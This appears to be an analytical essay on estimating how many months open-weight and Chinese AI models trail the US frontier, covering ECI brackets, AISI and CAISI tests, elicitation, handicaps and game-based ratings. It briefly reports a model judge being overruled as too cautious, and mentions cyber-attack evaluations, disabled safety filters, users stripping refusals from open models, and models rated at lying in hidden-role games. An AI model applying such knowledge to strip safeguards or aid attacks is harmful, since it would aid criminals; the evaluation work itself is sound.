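The choice of index makes the largest difference among the backward-looking figures. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI also covers other subjects. It includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot's own list of tests had none for cyber skills or long documents and little serious mathematics. scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. A company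 buying a coding assistant could reasonably regard K3 as six weeks behind, while a government asking about general capability should use the longer figure.

Trend lines give a longer lag than brackets on both indexes, probably because they describe the usual distance between the two countries, and K3 was closer than earlier Chinese releases would have predicted. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which came out 17 days later, is some evidence that K3 was not a one-off. Epoch AI rates Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4, less than a point below K3's later official score of 157.3.

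The official score is almost two points above the preliminary one but still lies between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. An advantage of the bracket is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same. The stopwatch gives a higher average because it also counts the older gap that K3 closed at 154 and 155 points, levels no Chinese model had reached before.

The 11-month figure is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that release, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The separate trend lines for two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, reach it sooner, in 8.6 and 8.8 months respectively.

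These bands are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score of 161, which has a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Chinese developers would need roughly half a year to cover that range at the rates scaling01 estimates for Moonshot and Z.ai (13.8 and 16.2 points a year).

### The leader's speed

If both sides improve at a steady rate, the two lags follow from the gap in points:

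backward-looking lag = gap ÷ leader's speed

forward-looking lag = gap ÷ follower's speed

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. When the follower improves more slowly, the forward-looking lag is longer, which helps explain why a lag of 6 months looking back can become 11 months looking ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Before that, it gained 6 a year. An 8-point gap is therefore about 7 months at the recent rate (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9) and 16 months at the earlier one.

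The lag between Chinese and American models shows the same effect. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. DeepSeek-V2, released that month, was only about four points behind GPT-4o, the American leader, on Epoch's current scale. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was five points behind Fable 5, but its lag was about five months. The lag was shorter because American developers, who had taken more than a year to make a small advance on GPT-4, were making advances of that size in a few months by 2026.

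The lag in months can therefore shrink while the follower falls further behind in capability, so reporting only the lag can make the follower appear to be catching up. If the leader gains 6 points a year, a follower 4 points behind has a lag of eight months. If the leader then speeds up to 14 points a year and the gap doubles to 8 points, the lag falls to about seven months.

A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, even if the leader releases nothing. The table's figures for K3 apply to its release day, when a follower's lag is usually smallest. Epoch instead averages the lag over every day, including days between releases.

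### Why Epoch AI reports four months and not seven

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January, and that the average gap was eight ECI points. At a rate of 14 points a year, eight points should be about seven months. Epoch compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

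Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Every ECI score is uncertain, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the whole index to each sample. If the open-weight model scores higher than a past frontier model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up with that model. Epoch then finds the most recent date when the frontier model was one the open-weight model has plausibly caught up with, and measures the time since that date.

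The rule favors the follower, since an open-weight model that scores lower in 94 out of 100 refits still counts as level. Epoch AI notes that the average lag would be six months if the open-weight model needed the higher central estimate.

The remaining month has more to do with the frontier score rising in jumps as models are released. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in Epoch's May data, scored 151.6. The frontier passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Epoch starts counting on the day the frontier passes the follower's score, so by central estimates K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on 28 May, the last day of the analysis. In effect, Epoch uses the shorter end of the bracket, because a smooth trend line would have reached 151.6 somewhat before Gemini 3 Pro's release and given a longer lag.

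Under the 5% rule, less certain scores produce a shorter reported lag, because the follower can more easily come out ahead in one refit out of 20. If Epoch tested the same models on more benchmarks and found the same central scores with less uncertainty, the reported lag would grow even though the models hadn't changed. Four months is therefore better read as the shortest lag reasonably consistent with the data. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago the frontier was at the open models' level, and the one to compare with other people's figures.

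Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, has the same puzzle. Epoch found an average lag of three months and a gap of about seven points, but seven points would be six months of progress at the current speed and more at the speed before reasoning models.

### Public and private benchmarks

All the ECI estimates could also be too short. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* measures the first effect.

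The study uses the stopwatch method on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For most of them it sets a score level every five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open-weight model reaching it. If the same two models set the lag at several levels on one benchmark, the study counts that pair once. This gives about 110 lags between 2023 and 2026. In spring 2026 the smoothed trend was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models makes almost no difference after July 2024.

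The study attributes this to developers of open-weight models leaving some benchmark material in their training data, tuning their models to the public tests, or both. It also speculates that the lag on real work is probably longer still, because large closed laboratories have more paying customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores.

How sharply CAISI's private PortBench separates strong models from weak ones probably explains much of V4 Pro's weak result on that test, but it is a weaker explanation for a gap measured in months. Sharper separation increases the difference in scores, but if both benchmarks measure the same ability, it should not change the dates on which each side reaches a given level. The private benchmarks must therefore measure something different, or something must favour one side.

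The study lists several things that could. Some of them lengthen the private lag in particular:

- **Winner's curse.** The first model to pass a level has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the closed side gets more chances at an early lucky pass.
- **Weaker hosting.** People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer and use another company's copy of the model. These copies sometimes perform slightly worse because of software faults.
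- **Partial leaks.** OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems. The company behind a closed model also receives the semi-private ARC-AGI questions whenever someone tests its model. These two families make up four of the eight private benchmarks, and any benefit goes to the closed side.

The measured gap will be too long if nobody tested the open-weight model that would have passed a level first, and too short if the missing model is closed. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for every level, whether the two recorded models could plausibly have been first, and dropped the cases that failed. They overruled it several times, always to restore a case they thought it had been too cautious about. That leaves room for judgement in many of the 110 data points.

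The public half is also weak because many of its scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, every open-weight result that marked the end of a lag was self-reported. If developers overstate their own models' scores, the public figure understates the true lag.

A commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one benchmark when it was clearly closer to the frontier than that. The researchers replied that the ten months referred to an old gap that K2.5 was the first open-weight model to close. Each such measurement is the time open-weight models took to close a particular gap, not the current lag of the model that closed it. The trend averages these times, so it can be longer than the lag estimated by bracketing the newest model.

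The private lag is probably longer than the public one, since the two sets of benchmarks share no tests and show the same pattern over time. But most of the known biases push the private figure up, so eight to ten months is probably somewhat high. CAISI's results fit a lower figure. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI avoids the hosting problem by downloading the models and running them on its own servers, and its tests include PortBench.

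### The estimates side by side

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates the gap in cybersecurity by testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as breaking encryption, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

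AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get today's frontier abilities without safeguards. This uses a measurement of past models as a forecast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and neither open model had matched them. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether future open models will.

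Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, includes two later estimates. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The most recent figures are forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If Moonshot were the only follower, and each release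 still arrived with the same lag, doubling the interval to 12 months would add three months to the average lag and six to the maximum.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 3 on average |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | China and US, ECI since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 |
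| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 on average (6 by central estimates) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 by bracket, 6.1 by trend |
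| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models and competitors | up to 9 (forecast) |

The rows use different rules, so the last column shouldn't be read as a trend. Estimates for a single model, GLM-5.2, show how much the rules matter. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would be a lag of two months at most. AISI's two kinds of test give four and seven months, and CAISI's overall comparison gives six. Epoch AI's September scores place it between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of seven to eight months.

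Estimates of the lag are safer to compare within one series than across series. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over five months. The October cyber estimate comes from a different organisation than AISI's and uses a different scale, so it doesn't show that the cyber lag has started growing again. For general capability in 2026, about half a year is a reasonable summary of the independent estimates.

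### When the follower learns from the leader

Turning a gap into months treats the two sides' progress as independent. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object that only part of Chinese capability comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training material, help from American models, and above all distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

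They are concerned with what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. A six-month lag doesn't mean the leader could stop for six months before being caught. In the formula for the forward-looking lag, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. If most of that speed comes from distillation, Chinese progress would also slow once there was nothing new to copy, but if most of it is home-grown, Chinese developers would continue at close to their present speed. The backward-looking lag could be six months in both cases, so measuring it wouldn't show which one is true.

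There is little evidence on how large the copied part is. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain that, but so could tuning to well-known tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading. The ECI does not show Chinese laboratories catching up.

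scaling01 also proposes a test. American companies filter what their models will do in cybersecurity, so those abilities should be hard to distil, and a model that relied on distillation should be weaker there than elsewhere. GLM-5.2's poor showing on AISI's simulated networks fits this prediction. CAISI's results point the other way, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall.

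## Testing both sides on equal terms

AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2's cyber ability in July 2026. To measure how far the model lagged, each had to choose a prompt, the software to run each model in, a limit on how long the model could work, and whether to switch off the American models' safeguards. Most of these choices are part of elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. If one side gets better elicitation, part of the measured gap comes from the test rather than from the models' abilities.

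### Prompts and agent software

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about one point on each of the three competitions, so an evaluator who gave only GPT-5.5 a suitable prompt could have reported a gap of six points or more.

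Agent software, often called a scaffold, gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-Bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and moved the score of Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by up to 15%. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7.4 points on the same benchmark, so the choice of scaffold could hide a lead of that size or double it. Epoch AI thinks weaker models depend more on the scaffold. If so, a crude scaffold would usually exaggerate the leader's advantage.

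Even the programming interface used to access a model can affect its score. Epoch AI cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use.

### Token limits

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators cap the number of tokens per task to control costs. A low cap tends to hide the gap between a stronger model and a weaker one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's figure rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, while older models gained less. Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks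 first, and often only the stronger model could have finished those.

The higher cap also made the frontier's progress over the past year look about 60% faster. A lag in months depends on the leader's speed as well as the gap in scores, so it may change much less than that gap does. AISI's own comparison fits this, since its retest at 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks matched the open-weight models to the same older closed models as before.

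How much a cap matters also depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than evaluators normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores rose by 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. HealthBench scores stopped rising at a small budget, and the usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro is already large.

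### Faulty hosting

Some of the companies that host open-weight models run them badly. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an earlier Z.ai model, on the same science questions through several hosting companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment but doesn't in its published rankings, so a careful evaluator would see a smaller gap between hosts.

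These faults widen the measured gap to closed models, and they are worst when a model is new, which is also when people most want to know how far behind it is. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes "widespread" differences between the company's own service and other hosts, and attributes many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings. Moonshot now publishes checks for hosts. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked for such faults by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

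### Safeguards on one side

If an evaluator leaves a closed model's safety filters on and counts each blocked task as a failure, the model looks less capable than it is and the measured gap shrinks. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without these filters, though the models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them. Under those conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

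Measuring what a criminal can do with an ordinary account requires the opposite setting, with every model configured as the public would find it. In a separate test of ten ExploitBench tasks run this way, GLM-5.2 never refused. A weaker model that attempts every task can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. Users can also remove the trained refusals from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. CAISI did not try this, so its safeguard results understate what a determined user could get from the model.

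### Models that outsiders cannot test

One reason Epoch AI's lags may be too short is that the frontier is usually measured using only released models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their public release. If a leader uses a model privately for two months before releasing it and its follower releases immediately, a lag calculated from release dates is two months too short.

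Internal use alone doesn't cause this error. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates models that a laboratory uses for sensitive internal work, but may also sell, from models that only the laboratory can use. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale but have little way of judging one that is kept inside the laboratory.

The error may grow if laboratories keep their best models private. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it private and sell smaller models distilled from it. Public tests would then measure the gap between two companies' products, which could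 be much smaller than the gap between their best models.

### Equal resources or best effort

An evaluator can compare two models in two defensible ways. One is to give both the same software, prompts and budget, which shows what would happen if a user swapped one model for the other and changed nothing else. The other is to give each model the setup that suits it best, which shows what each side could achieve at its best. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find the limits of current capability.

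Giving both models equal resources requires deciding which resource to equalize. Models differ greatly in price per token, so the same token cap can cost one side many times as much as the other. CAISI uses a weighted token count. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. This reflects the cost of a run better than a plain count does, but it still ignores price differences between models. A shared scaffold can also suit one model better than the other.

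Best-effort testing depends on the evaluator's skill and patience, and a developer usually knows its own model better than an outsider does. Long tuning can also fit the software to the test rather than improve the model's general performance. CAISI's evaluation is a compromise because it uses the same agent and budget for every model but runs GLM-5.2 with its developer's recommended settings. Best-effort testing is better for forecasting a real contest, provided both sides get similar care. Equal resources are better for tracking a gap over time, because a change in the result is then more likely to come from the models.

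McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at the same budgets, over a wide range. This gives each model a curve of score against budget. The vertical distance between two curves is the usual gap in scores, and the horizontal distance is how much larger a budget the weaker model needs to get the same score.

### The handicap as a measure

That horizontal distance is a handicap, the extra time, compute, money or material that the weaker side needs to match the stronger side. To measure it, an evaluator fixes the stronger side's budget, raises the weaker side's until the results match, and reports the ratio of the two budgets. A handicap of 4 means the weaker side needs four times the stronger side's budget.

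AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Its illustrative example is a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which works out at 5.4 points per doubling. A rival 11 points behind on a parallel curve would need about four times the budget to catch up, and one 22 points behind about 17 times.

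*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and ran 1,024 games for each pairing. Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute would therefore be rated about 150 points higher and, by Jones's estimate, win roughly two-thirds of games (the rating formula gives 70%).

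Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the first player wins two-thirds of the time. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute is worth exactly 400 points, a little less than in Hex. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

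The Hex programs also use compute during play, when they search through possible moves. Jones varied the size of that search and found that a program with a tenth of its rival's training compute could match it by using about 15 times as much compute during play. Each program's strength levels off as its search grows, however, and past that point more search will not close any remaining gap.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. For language models, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, more compute in use. It also finds that performance levels off, and that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks. The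 handicap therefore rises with task difficulty, and a single average multiple may be far too low for the hardest tasks.

### Chess without a rook

Chess has a traditional handicap called material odds, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games that the chess program Leela played without a rook against club players and masters, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. The project estimates that Leela is evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, and without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

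A handicap in one resource, such as material, means little unless the report also gives the others, such as time. The same rook handicap helps a human much less in fast games. In games with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, Leela performed almost 600 rating points better at rook odds than in Jerusalem. Organisers can also adjust the time to make a match fairer. Leela Chess Zero (2026) describes an online challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. After Leela had scored over 86% in 300 games against strong players, the organiser allowed an extra second per move.

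Leela's developers had trained a special network for games at odds, so these matches measure the stronger side's best effort. The players in Jerusalem were also young and probably stronger than their official ratings, so the estimate of 2400 is rough.

### When repeated attempts help

The simplest way to use more compute with a language model is to run it again. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Switching to short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. It added only six points on TerminalBench and three on SWE-Bench Pro, both programming tests, because a short run often ended before the model had made much progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the tokens helped only when the total was above about 23 million.

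On all five benchmarks tested, newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If every model gets ten short runs, the older ones will tend to look closer to the frontier than they would with one long run each.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. This is easy when a program passes its tests or a break-in works, but much harder with medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they were not.

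### What one budget buys

A comparison can change a lot if the two sides get equal money rather than equal tokens. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on its simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Price of one run | Full runs for $85 | Full runs for $850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | 1 | 10 |
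| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 71 | 714 |

GLM-5.2 got about as far into the network as Opus 4.5, so on this test it offers the same capability for little more than half the price. V4 Pro did not get as far, and its value depends on how much 71 attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each run has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

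| V4 Pro's chance of success in one run | Chance of at least one success in 71 runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 97% |

Suppose Opus 4.5 succeeded in half its runs. V4 Pro could match it for the same money with a success rate of just under 1% per run, so its low price would make up for a gap of about 800 rating points. These success rates are invented because AISI reports how many steps each model completed rather than success rates.

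The calculation fails if the runs are not independent. A model that averages 5% on a benchmark may have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 71 attempts would solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve one task in 20 and never the rest, in which case further attempts add nothing. AISI cannot tell whether the open models stall on its network because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. Further runs may get past a lapse in planning but not a missing skill. On a real network, failed attempts could also alert the defenders, which AISI's simulation does not penalise.

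The security company Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. With the invented rates above, Opus 4.5 would cost $170 per success, and V4 Pro would cost $119 at a success rate of 1%. The result depends on the token cap, because a very low cap produces few successes and a very high one adds the cost of continuing runs that have already gone wrong. A fair comparison uses the cap that gives each model its own lowest cost per success.

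On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. These are the strongest cost comparisons because the models were equally reliable, but they cover only work that the weaker model already does well. AISI used the developers' advertised prices for the open models but ran them through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

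### What a gap report should state

A reader can interpret a measured gap only if the report gives:

- the exact version of each model, the date of the test, and whether the public could use that version
- whether the comparison used equal resources or each side's best effort and, if equal, whether that meant tokens, time or money
- the prompts and agent software, and any tuning for one model in particular
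- the cap on each attempt, and whether scores were still rising when the models reached it
- the number of attempts, what feedback the models received, and how the evaluator chose the final answer
- who hosted each open-weight model, and which of the developer's published scores the evaluator reproduced
- which safeguards were active on each side, and how the evaluator scored refusals
- the price of a run for each model and the date of that price
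- the handicap at which the two sides drew level, or the largest budget at which they still had not

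## Rating systems by making them compete

A rating is calculated from wins and losses under fixed conditions, whereas a handicap varies the resources. Direct contests need no answer key, and they have no maximum score because a stronger opponent makes the test harder. But the result depends on what the contest rewards and which other systems compete.

### Fitting ratings to a table of results

The formula for rating points, turned round, predicts a result from the difference between two ratings:

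chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 120 points gives A a 67% chance of winning, and a lead of 241 points gives 80%. Statisticians call the same formula the Bradley-Terry model. It is the one-parameter model of item response theory with an opponent in place of the question.

Suppose three systems play 60 games in each pairing.

| Pairing | Result | Prediction after fitting |
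|---|---|---|
| A against B | 42–18 | 40–20 |
| B against C | 42–18 | 40–20 |
| A against C | 46–14 | 48–12 |

A has 88 wins in total, B has 60 and C has 32. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best-fitting ratings are those at which every system's predicted total equals its actual total. With C's rating set to 0 by convention, these are 241 for A and 120 for B. They match the totals even though their predictions for individual pairs of systems are slightly wrong.

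Arpad Elo's original method reaches such ratings gradually. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted chance), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, A gains 6.4 points for beating C and loses 25.6 for losing to it. Updating after each game suits human players, whose strength changes. A released language model has fixed weights, so evaluators usually fit all its games at once, which makes their order irrelevant.

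Evaluators usually estimate the margin of error by resampling the games and refitting the ratings hundreds of times, as Epoch AI does with benchmark scores. They then report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. In the invented table, A's lead over B has an interval of roughly 40 to 200 points, even after 180 games, and halving the interval's width would take four times as many games. The interval reflects only chance variation in which games are in the record. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that it excludes variation from generating new model answers, changing the judge or redesigning the tournament.

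### Game players and crowd favourites

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, run Game Arena, a series of contests between language models. It opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout, but the official ranking would come from more than a hundred matches between each pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report results for 39 models from four American developers, which played about 147,000 matches of ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. Software assigned more matches to closely matched pairs and fewer to pairs whose order was already clear, which required 62% fewer matches than a uniform schedule. Each game counts equally in the overall rating. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361,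 Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 43 points in these games, compared with about 170 on the Remote Labor Index.

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, rates models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The ratings come from the same formula, but a win means that a user preferred the answer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the weekly rankings, gives the overall scores for 16 to 22 November. The two contests disagree about how far apart the same models are:

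| Pair | Lead in Game Arena | Lead in Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon | 63 points (59% expected wins) | 7 points (51%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Fable 5.2 | 68 points (60%) | 24 points (53%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over Claude Opus 4.6 | 209 points (77%) | 0 points (50%) |

Fable 5.2 would be expected to beat Opus 4.6 in about three games out of four, yet users like their answers equally. Both results can be right, because many chatbot requests are easy enough for either model to answer well, and users then vote on style. Games keep getting harder as the opponent improves, but few customers need a model that plays Four in a Row well. User votes are more useful to a developer choosing a chatbot, and game results to somebody worried about strategic planning.

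Like a general benchmark index, an overall game rating can hide opposite strengths. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated within four points of each other in an earlier Game Arena release. Opus 5 won most of their board games, while Sol won at bargaining and at poker, the latter by 118 to 82.

### When the two sides have different jobs

Many games favour one seat. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones, whoever moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games, an advantage worth 82 rating points. Game Arena deals with this by replaying matches with the seats swapped and the same random setup. Swapping seats is enough when both players are trying to do the same thing.

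In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, one side lies about who it is and the other tries to find the liars. Each model then needs two role ratings, and the formula needs a term g for how far the game itself favours one side:

chance that A in role 1 beats B in role 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A₁ − B₂ + g) ÷ 400))

Suppose g is 120 points in favour of the honest side. Model X is rated 60 as an honest player and −20 as a liar, and model Y is rated 0 and 40. When X is honest and Y lies, X's advantage is 60 − 40 + 120 = 140 points, so X wins 69% of the time. When they swap roles, Y's advantage is 0 − (−20) + 120 = 140 points. The two models tie over a series with swapped roles, although X is better at finding liars and Y is better at lying.

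The value of g is partly a choice. Adding 50 to every rating in role 1 and subtracting 50 from g leaves all the predictions the same, so the evaluator must decide what equal skill means across two different roles. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) uses a word game in which civilians look for an undercover player. Civilians won two-thirds of the games between players it treated as equally skilled, which converts to the 120 points used above. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, instead measure the bias by having every player move at random. This gives a clear baseline, but the bias may change with skill. For example, the first player in Four in a Row can always win with perfect play, but beginners don't play well enough to use that advantage.

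He and colleagues tested ten models on 22 social games. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 on the Resistance side, the highest of the ten, and 1076 as a spy. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 and 1050, so the gap between them was 693 points on the Resistance side and 26 as a spy. GPT-5-mini does well on the Resistance side because it keeps spies off the teams it proposes. The ratings are rough, since each model played about 27 games of Resistance in each role, but a gap of 693 points is too large to be due to luck.

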